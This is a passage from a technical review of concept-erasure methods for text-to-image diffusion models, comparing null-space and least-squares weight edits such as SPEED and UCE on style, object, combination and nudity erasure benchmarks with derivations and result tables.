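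Most of SPEED's FID advantage over UCE also has little to do with null spaces. It comes from editing only the values, whereas UCE edits both keys and values. When Li and colleagues applied SPEED to both matrices, the mean FID rose from 29.4 to 42.0, close to UCE's 44.5, while Van Gogh's CLIP score stayed almost the same at 26.24. SPEED still lowered the CLIP score much further than UCE at a similar FID, so its other components do help.

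### A retained list longer than the space

These tests used a retained list of 1,734 artistic styles collected by Gandikota and colleagues. Because the list can span all 768 dimensions, the edit has to treat directions with small singular values as if they were in its null space. A short list would avoid this but leave most artists' styles unprotected from the edit.

The bound that Zhang and colleagues give for the resulting damage, the size of the update times the first ignored singular value, has a short proof. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of the retained matrix $C$, and $u_j$ the corresponding directions. The $i$-th retained embedding is then $p_i=\sum_j \sigma_j v_{ij}u_j$, where the squares of the coefficients $v_{ij}$ add up to at most one. An edit that protects only the $k$ strongest directions has the form $\Delta=ZU^\top$, with the remaining directions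 as the columns of $U$. Only the terms with $j>k$ contribute to the damage:

$$\lVert\Delta p_i\rVert\;\le\;\lVert Z\rVert\Big(\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2v_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\;\lVert Z\rVert\,\sigma_{k+1}.$$

For SPEED the bound can be made concrete. Its cut-off of 0.1 applies to the singular values of $CC^\top$, which are the squares of those of $C$, so $\sigma_{k+1}$ is below 0.32. The penalty on the size of the update limits the other factor. For a single target whose part in the free directions is $x$, and which calls for an output change $b$, the penalised solution is

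$$Z=\frac{b\,x^\top}{1+\lVert x\rVert^2},\qquad \lVert Z\rVert=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{1+\lVert x\rVert^2}\,\lVert b\rVert\le\tfrac12\lVert b\rVert .$$

Multiplying the two limits shows that no listed style moves by more than 16 percent of the change that Van Gogh's erasure calls for.

That guarantee is fairly good, but the plain null-space edit did badly in practice. Without any of SPEED's refinements to the list, the mean FID of the other four artists was 50.4, worse than UCE's. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the approximated null space. If the plain version used the same cut-off, the bound allows some damage of that kind. But the bound covers only one stored vector per artist, while the embeddings in a real prompt vary with context and can extend further into the free directions.

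A very long list of artists can weaken the erasure and increase this leakage, because each added artist tends to shrink $x$. The penalty shrinks the leak and the erasure by the same factor, so their ratio still grows as $1/\lVert x\rVert$, as it did for objects.

### What the three remedies contribute

While erasing Van Gogh's style, Li and colleagues added their remedies one by one: the equality constraints for the start token and the empty prompt, the filter, and the perturbed copies.

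| Version of the null-space edit | CLIP score, Van Gogh | Mean FID, four other artists |
|---|---|---|
| No remedies | 27.20 | 50.4 |
| Equality constraints | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| Equality constraints and filter | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| The same, plus copies with random noise | 26.30 | 32.6 |
| The same, with directed noise instead (SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.4 |

The filter makes the largest difference, and improves both columns, as the argument about $\lVert x\rVert$ predicts. It normally has to remove at least 967 of the 1,734 styles to leave any exact null space. When Li and colleagues raised the threshold to remove more styles, the edit erased Van Gogh more thoroughly but damaged the other artists' styles more, because the shorter list no longer covered enough of them. Lowering the threshold made both results worse.

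SPEED attributes the benefit of the copies to wider coverage, but the algebra offers a simpler explanation. The directed noise points along a single direction, so a style and its ten copies have the same component in every perpendicular direction. If all the copies survive a second round of filtering, the corresponding entries of $CC^\top$ become eleven times as large. Directions that had fallen just below the cut-off then exceed it, and the edit protects them. Apart from the noise direction, adding ten copies is then equivalent to lowering the cut-off from 0.1 to about 0.009. This would also explain why preservation improved up to ten copies and got worse between ten and twenty, since every further copy shrinks the null space. Running the edit with a lower cut-off and no copies would test this explanation.

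The result for random noise is harder to reconcile with the published formula. Standard normal noise in all 768 directions, added to ten copies of hundreds of styles, would push every direction above the cut-off and leave none to edit. Yet the version with random noise erased Van Gogh's style as effectively as the final version. The noise in the experiment may have been much weaker than in the formula.

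### Double projection on five painters

Zhang and colleagues erased five painters, again from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had used an image classifier trained on photographs for objects, but no such classifier recognises painters. Instead, they used CLIP to pick the label that best fitted each picture from a list of 11 to 16 labels for each artist. Every list contained all five painters' names, some general terms such as "classical art", and phrases specific to the artist.

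| Painter | Recognised before | Left after UCE | Left after double projection | Loss on other painters, UCE | Loss on other painters, double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Warhol | 86.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Caravaggio | 82.0% | 16.0% | 11.5% | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Pablo Picasso | 81.5% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Rembrandt | 85.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% | –1.0 points | –1.4 points |
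| Van Gogh | 63.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 0.8 points | –1.3 points |
| Mean | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

Double projection erased each painter's style slightly more thoroughly than UCE did. It had little room to improve preservation, because UCE lost only about one point on the other painters, compared with 6.7 on objects. The null-space constraint was therefore much less useful for these five styles than for the ten objects.

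Double projection left 11.7 percent for styles and 0.8 percent for objects, but the ratio between these figures doesn't measure how much harder styles are to erase, because the style test used far fewer labels. The object classifier has a thousand classes, so it seldom assigns the erased object's label by chance. CLIP used a short list of labels for each artist. Picasso's list had 14, so a random pick would be correct 7 percent of the time.

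The label lists also affect the comparison between painters. Van Gogh's includes "Starry Night scene", "sunflower painting" and "cypress trees". If only his name counted as a hit, a picture that CLIP labelled "Starry Night scene" would count as erased even if it looked like a Van Gogh. This may be why CLIP recognised him in only 63 percent of the unedited model's pictures. Picasso's 26 percent seems to be due to something about his pictures or his label list rather than to linear editing in particular, because none of the other methods got below 24.5 percent, including one that prunes neurons and one that uses adversarial training.

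### Can CLIP detect a style?

The two laboratories got different results for UCE. In the test by Li and colleagues, it reduced Van Gogh's CLIP score only from 28.75 to 28.10, which looks like almost no erasure. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the share of pictures recognised as Van Goghs from 63 to 7 percent. Different retained lists and prompts could account for some of the gap, but the two measures can also give different results for the same pictures. A classification depends only on the order of the scores, which a small drop can change. Suppose a picture scores 28.7 against "Van Gogh" and 28.2 against "post-impressionist art". If the first score falls by 0.65 and the second does not change, the best label becomes "post-impressionist art" and the picture counts as erased.

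An average score is also hard to interpret because a prompt such as "Van Gogh style painting of the night sky with bold strokes" mostly describes the subject. If the score compares the picture with the entire prompt, a night sky by any painter will match much of it. Even a perfect erasure would then score well above zero, and its score would differ from prompt to prompt. One could estimate this baseline by having the unedited model draw the same scenes with "art" in place of the artist's name and scoring the results against the original prompts. Without the baseline, nobody can tell from SPEED's 26.29 whether the style is gone or half of it remains.

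Other figures from Li and colleagues also suggest that the CLIP score misses much of the change in the pictures. UCE and SPEED changed the Van Gogh pictures by nearly the same amount as measured by FID (133.9 and 131.0), although their CLIP scores differ by 1.8 points. For the four artists the edits were meant to preserve, neither method changed the CLIP score by more than 0.3 points, while FID reached 62. Those pictures had visibly changed as a set but still matched their prompts as well as before.

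They argue that moderate CLIP scores suffice and that very low ones are a sign of "over-erasure". They support this with a human study in which 30 participants judged whether a character was gone from the pictures. The participants said yes for 98.5 percent of SPEED's pictures and 98.8 percent of RECE's, even though RECE had much lower CLIP scores. But the characters were Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, who are easy to recognise, so the study does not show that people would agree about a style.

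CLIP can evidently identify a famous style from a short list most of the time, but it has not been shown to measure how much of a style remains. Its labels also become unreliable for less distinctive painters.

### Painters who resemble the target

The tests so far involve a few famous painters with very different styles. A harder test is whether the model can still imitate a painter who closely resembles the erased one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, to test this kind of similarity. They erased one painter and then asked for similar ones, such as Cézanne and Bernard after erasing Van Gogh. They did the same with objects, for example erasing "cat" and asking for tigers and cheetahs. People first checked that existing models could draw every concept well. Each concept had more than ten prompts,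 with ten pictures per prompt, and CLIP was the classifier.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept, averaged over 10 erased objects and 15 erased artists. Receler and AdvUnlearn are training methods that use adversarial prompts, and ESD is Erased Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
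| Unedited model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

Every method reduced recognition of similar artists more than recognition of similar objects. The difference is only about one point for MACE, but Receler lowered recognition by 20 points for similar objects and 46 for similar artists. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that styles are harder to separate from their neighbours than objects are. However, CLIP recognised only 69 percent of the similar artists before any edit, so some of the later loss may come from CLIP's unreliability on these artists.

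UCE preserved similar artists best, with a loss of 8 points. Amara and colleagues give an uncertainty of 4.3 points for each of the two figures behind this loss, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. Weak erasure does not explain the result, since MACE left about as much of the erased artists, yet similar artists lost 20 points. An edit tied closely to a name does less damage to similar artists but is easy to get around by rephrasing. When the prompt paraphrased the target or used a related term, CLIP still recognised the target in 52 percent of UCE's pictures, compared with 37 percent of MACE's and 81 percent of the unedited model's.

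The benchmark includes no null-space edit. Each method kept its default list of protected concepts, so the similar artists may not have been protected. The two-dimensional example predicts that a closed-form edit will damage similar concepts that are not on the list. The obvious next experiment is to add those artists to the list.

### How many directions does one concept need?

The problem of close neighbours extends beyond painters. In *SuMa* (2025), Nguyen, Tran and Pham argue that what they call narrow concepts, such as a breed of dog, "Grumpy Cat" or Elon Musk, are hard to erase because they lie so close to others that should be kept, and that a single embedding does not represent them fully.

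Their evidence comes from textual inversion, which trains a new token until it makes the model draw a given concept. They collected many such tokens for each of five concepts and erased one token with Concept Ablation. This also disabled the rest, whose cosine similarity to the erased token was between 0.6 and 1. When they ran textual inversion again on the edited model, they found new tokens that brought the concept back. The cosine similarity between the new and old tokens was only 0.3 to 0.4.

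Repeating the cycle gave a growing set of tokens. Once the set had three tokens, later tokens had an average similarity above 0.6 to its span. Renewed textual inversion succeeded 85 percent of the time when two tokens were erased together, and 3 percent of the time when three were.

On this evidence, a concept is more like a small subspace than a point. For a null-space edit, every direction in that subspace would need a component outside the retained span, so each target would use up several dimensions instead of one. The analogy with a linear edit is loose, however, because a token with a cosine of 0.6 to a subspace has 80 percent of its length outside it, which an edit confined to the subspace would not affect. The erasure in this experiment retrained the model, and its effect evidently generalised beyond the three tokens. A closed-form edit might need to cover more tokens.

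Nguyen and colleagues propose SuMa, which trains the key and value matrices to map the target's subspace onto a nearby reference subspace. They build the reference from tokens taken early in textual inversion, when the tokens still produce a generic version of the concept, such as an ordinary cat instead of Grumpy Cat. These tokens are closer to the target than the ordinary word is, with a distance of 0.64 instead of 1.23 for the robot R2-D2 and 0.72 instead of 0.96 for the English springer. A closer reference requires a smaller change to the weights, which should reduce the damage to other concepts. Nguyen and colleagues report that SuMa erases both artistic styles and narrower concepts robustly while keeping image quality good. SuMa does not force the change to be zero on a list of protected concepts, so its success would not show that a null-space edit can do the same.

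### Shared traits and nonlinear structure

Li and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that linear projections "may not fully capture the nonlinear interactions between concepts", particularly for subtle styles. Amara and colleagues use "concept entanglement" for any damage that spreads to related concepts, whatever its cause. Neither team trained classifiers on the embeddings to check whether nonlinear ones could separate concepts that linear ones could not. The subspaces in *SuMa* are linear.

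When a prompt names the artist, the strict form of nonlinear entanglement seems unlikely at the point where the edit acts. "Van Gogh" and "Monet" are different tokens with different embeddings, and a linear classifier would probably distinguish them easily. The similarities between the two painters are mostly visual and appear later, in the image network. A closed-form edit changes only the key and value matrices, through which text enters that network. If the edit leaves the outputs of these matrices unchanged for every token of a Monet prompt, the model generates the same image as before, however similar the two painters' styles are.

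Methods that retrain parts of the image network outside the cross-attention layers are more likely to damage styles that share visual traits with the erased one. ESD has two versions, one that changes only the cross-attention layers and one that changes the rest of the network. In tests by Li and colleagues, erasing Van Gogh gave the other four artists a mean FID of 104 with the cross-attention version and 137 with the second version. Erasing Monet gave 100 and 129, but erasing Picasso gave almost equal scores of 91 and 95. The second version also lowered the CLIP scores of Van Gogh and Monet further, so the extra damage may partly reflect stronger erasure.

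An overly long list of protected concepts, a neighbour missing from that list, and embeddings that shift with the prompt could together produce all the damage in these experiments, so none of it requires a nonlinear explanation. To make a case for nonlinear entanglement, researchers would have to protect the neighbour's embeddings in the prompts they test, confirm that the target still has a substantial part outside the span of those embeddings, and then show that a linear edit fails where a nonlinear one succeeds.

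## Prompts that combine several concepts

A request for Snoopy in the style of Van Gogh combines two concepts. An engineer may want to remove one and keep the other, so that the model draws some other dog in Van Gogh's style. In other cases, both concepts are harmless and only the combination is objectionable, as with a child smoking a cigarette. *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, 2025) presents a method that tries to erase such combinations with little damage to the individual concepts. The method uses a language model to identify combinations that share a theme, then decouples the high-level features that occur together. Whether a linear edit can do either task depends on how the text encoder represents a combination.

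### Forbidding a pair but not its parts

Take four prompts: a child with a cigarette, a child with a balloon, a man with a cigarette and a man with a balloon. Only the first is forbidden. Suppose the encoder represents each prompt by adding a vector for the person to a vector for the object, with $a$ for the child, $b$ for the cigarette, $c$ for the man and $d$ for the balloon. Then

$$a+b=(a+d)+(c+b)-(c+d).$$

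The three sums on the right are the permitted prompts. An edit $\Delta$ that protects them maps each of them to zero, and because $\Delta$ is linear, $\Delta(a+b)=0+0-0=0$. The forbidden prompt therefore gives the same output as before, whatever anchor the engineer picks. The result still holds if we add a vector for the words that all four prompts share, because the right-hand side then contains two copies of it minus one, which leaves one copy, as on the left.

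This failure occurs even when many dimensions are free. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that additive embeddings of $n_1$ first parts and $n_2$ second parts span at most $n_1+n_2-1$ dimensions. Twenty kinds of people and thirty objects make 600 pairs, whose embeddings span at most 49 of the 768 dimensions. The null space is then very large, but it contains no edit that changes a single forbidden pair.

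A least-squares edit can change the forbidden pair only by damaging the permitted prompts. By the equation above, the forbidden prompt's output cannot move further than the three permitted outputs move in total, so at least one of them must move at least a third as far. UCE without its identity term, and with equal weight on all four prompts, moves the forbidden output 75 percent of the way to its anchor and each permitted output by 25 percent of that distance. With ten kinds of people, ten objects and the other 99 pairs protected, the forbidden output moves only 19 percent of the way, and the outputs for the 18 pairs that share its person or object move by 9 percent each. Protecting more pairs therefore reduces the damage to each but also prevents most of the erasure.

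The same assumption makes the first task easy. Let $a$ now stand for Snoopy, $c$ for an ordinary dog and $b$ for Van Gogh's style. If an edit protects dogs in every style and satisfies $\Delta(a-c)=-W(a-c)$, then

$$(W+\Delta)(a+b)=W(a+b)+\Delta(a-c)=W(c+b),$$

because $\Delta(c+b)=0$. The model draws a dog in Van Gogh's style, and the edit works equally well for every other style. It requires only that $a-c$ has a part outside the span of the retained embeddings.

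The four prompts with the child and the man lie at the corners of a parallelogram, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. A linear classifier can therefore identify the forbidden prompt, which means the edit fails because of linear overlap, not nonlinear entanglement. The classifier would also fail if the label were an exclusive-or, which groups opposite corners.

### How nearly do CLIP's embeddings add up?

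A text encoder that takes context into account may escape the proof, because "cigarette" after "child" can have a different embedding from the one that addition predicts. Write $e$ for the embedding of each prompt. The departure from additivity is

$$m=e_{\text{child, cigarette}}-e_{\text{child, balloon}}-e_{\text{man, cigarette}}+e_{\text{man, balloon}} .$$

The last three terms lie in the retained span, so the part of the forbidden embedding outside that span is no longer than $m$. If $m$ lies outside the span, a null-space edit exists. But a short $m$ requires a large update, which can badly damage prompts that are not on the list.

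In Stable Diffusion 1.4, only some tokens can carry $m$. CLIP's text encoder computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it, so "child" has the same embedding before "cigarette" as before "balloon". The combination can affect only the embeddings of "cigarette" and the tokens after it, including the end-of-text token.

A result by Trager and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect $m$ to be small. They show that, under the probability model used in CLIP's training, embeddings of combined captions are additive exactly when the parts are independent given the image. For these prompts, independence means that once the image is known, learning which object the caption names gives no further information about the person. This is roughly true of many pairs, since one can usually recognise a person and an object separately.

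One test of additivity replaced the embeddings of attribute–object captions with their best additive approximation, computed from simple averages. On MIT-States, a collection of photographs, sums drawn from just 360 vectors replaced 28,175 caption embeddings. CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right pair for an image rose from 7.7 to 11.5 percent there, but fell from 12.4 to 10.8 percent on a collection of shoe pictures. The approximation evidently keeps most of what CLIP uses for classification, although accuracy was low throughout. However, classification uses one vector for the whole caption, whereas cross-attention uses one for each token.

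Trager and colleagues also applied the method to the full sequence of token embeddings in Stable Diffusion 2.1, with five colours and four objects. In "A photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green", whereas the additive version of the prompt produced a green-coloured house. A linear edit may therefore be able to target a pair more easily when the pair has a special meaning of its own than when it is a literal combination like the child and the cigarette.

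The other evidence is mostly pictures. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) shows that adding and subtracting token embeddings can add or remove objects, and *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) finds that CLIP arranges combined concepts like the corners of a cube. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) averaged the embeddings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake". Both concepts appeared in 41.5 percent of the images and only one in 55.2 percent, but the test included only pairs already known to be able to appear together.

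The length of $m$ determines how large an edit must be. Measuring it requires only the text encoder and four prompts for each pair, but classification accuracy and pictures don't reveal it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that image embeddings must have a linear structure for simple linear tests to recognise concepts in new combinations. If the same holds for text embeddings, a linear edit cannot forbid a single combination in a model that handles new combinations well, so the limit may be hard to avoid.

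### Red birds, wine glasses and bicycles

For the largest test of combined prompts, which concerns the first task, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built the SEE benchmark, described in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses such as "vehicle" and "food". Each prompt names an object, either alone or with a size, a colour, a material or any combination of these. There are three options for each attribute, which makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated four pictures per prompt, and used CLIP and three visual question-answering models to check what the pictures contained.

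Erasing a concept should also remove its variants and subclasses. The table gives CLIP's results in percent. The fourth column covers prompts that name a subclass, such as "car", after a superclass, such as "vehicle", has been erased. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) calculated the averages for that column in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. The last column shows how often a retained object took on an attribute that the prompt gave to the target.

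| Method | Target and its variants still recognised | Other concepts recognised | Superclass recognised through its subclasses | Target's attribute on the retained object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 81.3 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 84.3 | 60.9 |
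| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 83.5 | 60.0 |

Only UCE and RECE are purely linear edits, and neither is a null-space edit. MACE is partly linear, SPM adds small trained adapters, and the other two methods retrain parts of the model.

The edits often removed a plain object but missed its variants. In the published example, every method erased "bird", yet the models still drew a red bird. The further a variant was from the target in meaning or number of attributes, the more often it survived. A linear edit misses these variants because it doesn't cover how embeddings change with context, and "bird" has a different embedding after "red". Golf balls survive for the same reason when an edit changes only the last token of the name.

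Erasure damaged other concepts most when they resembled the target. Erasing "cup" with UCE reduced recognition of wine glasses from 91 to 47 percent, whereas in EraseBench, UCE lowered recognition of similar objects by only about 2 points. SEE's longer prompts may explain part of the gap, but the lists of concepts to retain and other settings could also matter, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of UCE's general effect.

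Saha and colleagues also rank forks, beds and toasters as easy for the methods to erase, and cars, couches and teddy bears as hard, but much of the apparent difference existed before the edit. CLIP recognised the easy objects in only 37 to 38 percent of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 95 to 97 percent for the hard ones. After editing with UCE, about a quarter of the original recognition remained for forks and about a third for cars.

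Erasing a broad concept left its subclasses almost entirely intact. The models still drew bicycles after "vehicle" was erased, and pizza after "food" was erased. The linear and trained methods did about equally badly, so linearity does not explain the failure. A text encoder gives "vehicle" and "bicycle" different embeddings, so an edit that redirects one need not redirect the other. The simplest remedy is to add the subclasses to the list of targets.

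Dai and colleagues provide evidence that the missing words are the main problem. They started from Semantic Surgery, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and subtracts the target's direction from the prompt's embeddings when it detects the target there. They added a search of WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of mammal. The search alone reduced the recognition of superclasses through their subclasses from 29.5 to 12.2 percent, and their full method, HGSS, reduced it to 10.0 percent. HGSS preserved other concepts in only 30 percent of cases, although they warn that they used a different set of preserved prompts, so this figure is not comparable with those in the table.

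The pictures that Li and colleagues publish for their null-space edit look much more encouraging than these averages. Snoopy disappears, while Hello Kitty and SpongeBob remain almost unchanged. These pictures show what the edit can do, but not how often it succeeds, particularly when one prompt contains both an erased and a retained concept.

### Attributes that move to another object

Saha and colleagues tested whether erasing one object from a model moves its attributes to another object in the same image. One type of prompt they used was "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". After "bench" was erased, the model drew a wooden bird. The unedited model already made this kind of mistake in 35 percent of cases, and the edits raised the rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. Sizes moved more often than colours or materials.

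Even a perfect null-space edit might not prevent this. If it redirects "bench" and leaves the outputs for "wooden" and "bird" unchanged, the prompt still instructs the model to make something wooden. If the anchor produces no visible object, the bird may be the only thing left that can be wooden. In this prompt, the embedding of "bird" also contains information from the earlier word "wooden", so protecting that embedding protects this information too.

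The 35 percent is therefore an imperfect baseline, because the bench was usually present in those pictures. A better comparison would give the unedited model the same prompt with the anchor in place of "bench". If the bird turned wooden as often as it does after the edit, the absence of the bench would be enough to explain the error.

Attaching attributes more firmly to their nouns can help. HGSS adjusts the prompt's embeddings during the early denoising steps so that the model's attention for each remaining attribute and its noun falls on the same part of the picture. With HGSS, 38.3 percent of attributes were misplaced, close to the unedited model's level, compared with 82.2 percent with Semantic Surgery. Most of the improvement came from the WordNet search, which alone lowered the figure to 42.4 percent.

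Saha and colleagues also examined where the target's token drew attention. In an unedited model, attention concentrates on an object that appears in the picture and spreads out when the object is missing. After editing, however, attention stayed concentrated when the erasure succeeded and scattered over the background when it failed. For edits to the key matrix, one possible explanation is that a fully redirected target has the anchor's key and attends where the anchor would, while a partly redirected one has a key that matches no part of the picture well. The correlation does not establish this explanation, which would not account for the pattern if the anchor had nothing to attend to.

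### Erasing variants one by one

Even when Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" in a single edit, the models still drew the object. Erasing the variants one after another worked better for every method they tried, although models edited with RECE or MACE still drew something like a couch.

For an edit with a penalty on the size of its update, a simple calculation accounts for the difference. Suppose that $T$ targets have nearly the same embedding, of length 1, and share an anchor, and that the penalty has weight $\lambda$. A single joint edit leaves a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+T)$ of the distance to the anchor. Separate edits each start from the current weights and reduce the remaining distance by the factor $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$, so together they leave

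$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\right)^{T}<\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+T}\qquad\text{for } T\ge 2 .$$

With $\lambda=10$ and 63 variants, the joint edit leaves 14 percent of the distance, while the separate edits leave 0.2 percent. The penalty applies only to each step, so the total change can become much larger.

Repeated steps can increase unintended changes to other concepts for the same reason, as the object tests by Kumar and colleagues suggest. The comparison of one-by-one and joint erasure measured only how well each method removed the target, so the method that removed it better may also have damaged other concepts more.

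### Damage to unrelated combinations

An edit can also affect prompts that contain no part of the target. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used sixteen methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested the edited models on harmless combinations such as a green banana and a brown dog. Their two benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, check whether a picture has the right colours, positions and numbers of objects.

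UCE and RECE are again the linear weight edits, and MACE is partly linear. SAFREE also uses a projection, but applies it to the prompt's embeddings instead of the weights. The table shows a selection of the methods. Its second column gives the share of 200 prompts on which the erasure succeeded, and the last column comes from GenEval.

| Method | Erasure | Colour | Position in the picture | Counting | Mean of eight skills | Two objects |
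|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.321 | 0.351 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 0.324 | 0.268 |
| RECE | 97.5% | 0.314 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.304 | – |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.321 | 0.343 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.199 |
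| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.003 |

UCE's mean score rose slightly even though it scored 22 percent lower than the unedited model on positions and 24 percent lower on drawing two objects together, because it scored 16 percent higher on shapes. UCE's score also fell by 38 percent on GenEval's separate test of position, but that result means little. Every change reported for this test is a multiple of one-thirteenth, which suggests that the unedited model passed on only 13 pictures and UCE on 8.

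Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between strong erasure and the ability to combine concepts, but their results support this less clearly than they claim. The loss evidently depends more on the choice of method than on the strength of erasure alone. Four methods that erased nudity on every prompt lost between 37 and 84 percent of their mean score. But ACE erased it on 99.5 percent of prompts with no loss, and one version of ResAlign reached 100 percent with a loss of 3 percent. MACE erased less than either and lost 17 percent.

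They attribute the damage to concepts being entangled in features that a model uses for many purposes. But the test doesn't show whether the cause is nonlinear structure, linear overlap or gaps in the retained set. For a linear edit, gaps are the easiest of these to rule out, because words for colours, numbers and positions form a short list, and protecting them would use few dimensions. Protecting them in varied prompts would use more.

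Most of the damage would not have shown up in FID on ordinary captions. AdvUnlearn's mean score fell by 37 percent, but its FID rose only from 17.9 to 18.5.

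## Nudity and other concepts that prompts do not name

A prompt for a church or a Van Gogh contains a word whose embedding an engineer can edit. Other concepts can appear in images without being named. A prompt about a life-drawing class, for example, may produce a nude figure although no word in it means "nudity". Violence and freedom are even harder to edit, because they have no typical object and many different scenes evoke them. No single embedding represents such concepts, so editing one word's embedding addresses only a small part of what leads the model to depict them.

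*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual test, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). It contains 4,703 prompts that people wrote for image generators, on subjects including sexual content, violence and self-harm. Many never mention the content they produce, and only 1.5 percent count as toxic, so a word filter would miss most of them.

Schramowski and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion can produce nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using the nationality followed by "body" as the prompt. On average, 35 percent of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan over 75 percent did. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 training images that CLIP placed closest to "japanese body", 90 percent were explicit, compared with an average of 22 percent across the 50 countries.

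An engineer would want to protect both "japanese" and "body", but the null-space guarantee then works against erasure, because an edit that preserves the outputs for every token in a prompt also preserves the picture, including any nudity.

### Erasure through neighbouring words

An edit with a single target $c$ moves every other output along the same line as the target's. For a null-space edit without a size penalty, an embedding $v$ moves by this multiple of the target's own change:

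$$g(v)=\frac{x^\top U^\top v}{\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

where $x=U^\top c$ is the part of the target outside the retained span. When the target is a church, any sizeable $g(v)$ for another concept is collateral change. When a prompt does not name the target, $g(v)$ is the only thing that can erase it. The engineer needs $g$ to be near one for embeddings that lead to nudity and near zero for harmless ones.

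The edit does nothing to ensure this, because $g$ depends on how well a word's embedding aligns with that of "nudity", not on what the model draws for that word. The edit may therefore damage the output for "skin" or "statue", whose embeddings may align well, and still miss a prompt that reliably produces nude figures but aligns poorly.

Researchers could use I2P to test for nonlinear entanglement by labeling each prompt with how often the unedited model generates nudity from it, then training a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the prompt embeddings. If the linear classifier succeeded, a better choice of direction might fix the edit. If both failed, the prompt's text alone would not determine whether nudity appears, and much would depend on the image network and the starting noise. None of the erasure studies described below runs this test.

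### Nudity on I2P

Li and colleagues erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the empty prompt as the anchor. They then used NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, to check the images that the edited models generated from I2P prompts. The last five methods in the table involve training.

| Method | Images flagged for nudity | FID on ordinary captions | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
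| UCE | 24% | 38.6 | 1.2 |
| RECE | 14% | 40.4 | 1.5 |
| SPEED | 20% | 37.8 | 3.6 |
| SPEED with extra rounds | 10% | 39.5 | 4.5 |
| MACE | 21% | 52.8 | 55 |
| RACE | 23% | 42.7 | 2,910 |
| Receler | 13% | 40.3 | 5,560 |
| CPE | 7% | 48.2 | 500 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4% | 57.2 | 15,860 |

Trained methods have the two lowest shares, but training does not guarantee a low share. RACE took 49 minutes and did about as well as UCE, which took one second. AdvUnlearn erased the most, but it took more than four hours and changed ordinary pictures more than any other method.

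Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that after a UCE edit the word "nudity" produced landscapes and other harmless pictures, but other embeddings still produced nude figures. Their method, RECE, therefore adds further rounds of editing that cover such embeddings too. Without a penalty to limit these extra edits, the model could no longer draw good pictures of unrelated concepts.

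Li and colleagues also added rounds like RECE's to SPEED. The extra rounds lowered the share of flagged images by 10 points with either edit, from 24 to 14 percent for UCE and from 20 to 10 percent for SPEED, and raised FID by less than 2. Replacing UCE with SPEED lowered the share by only 4 points, with or without the extra rounds, so covering more of the concept's embeddings evidently mattered more than the kind of linear edit.

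The 4-point gap may have little to do with the null space. For nudity, SPEED's retained set contains only the empty prompt, and a separate constraint covers the start token, so at least 766 of the 768 dimensions remain free. Only the general penalty on the size of the update protects everything else the model can draw, and an ordinary least-squares edit can include that penalty too. SPEED also edits only the value matrices, which could explain some of the gap. Chance could also explain some of it, since a 4-point gap between two sets of 300 pictures, for example, would not be unusual.

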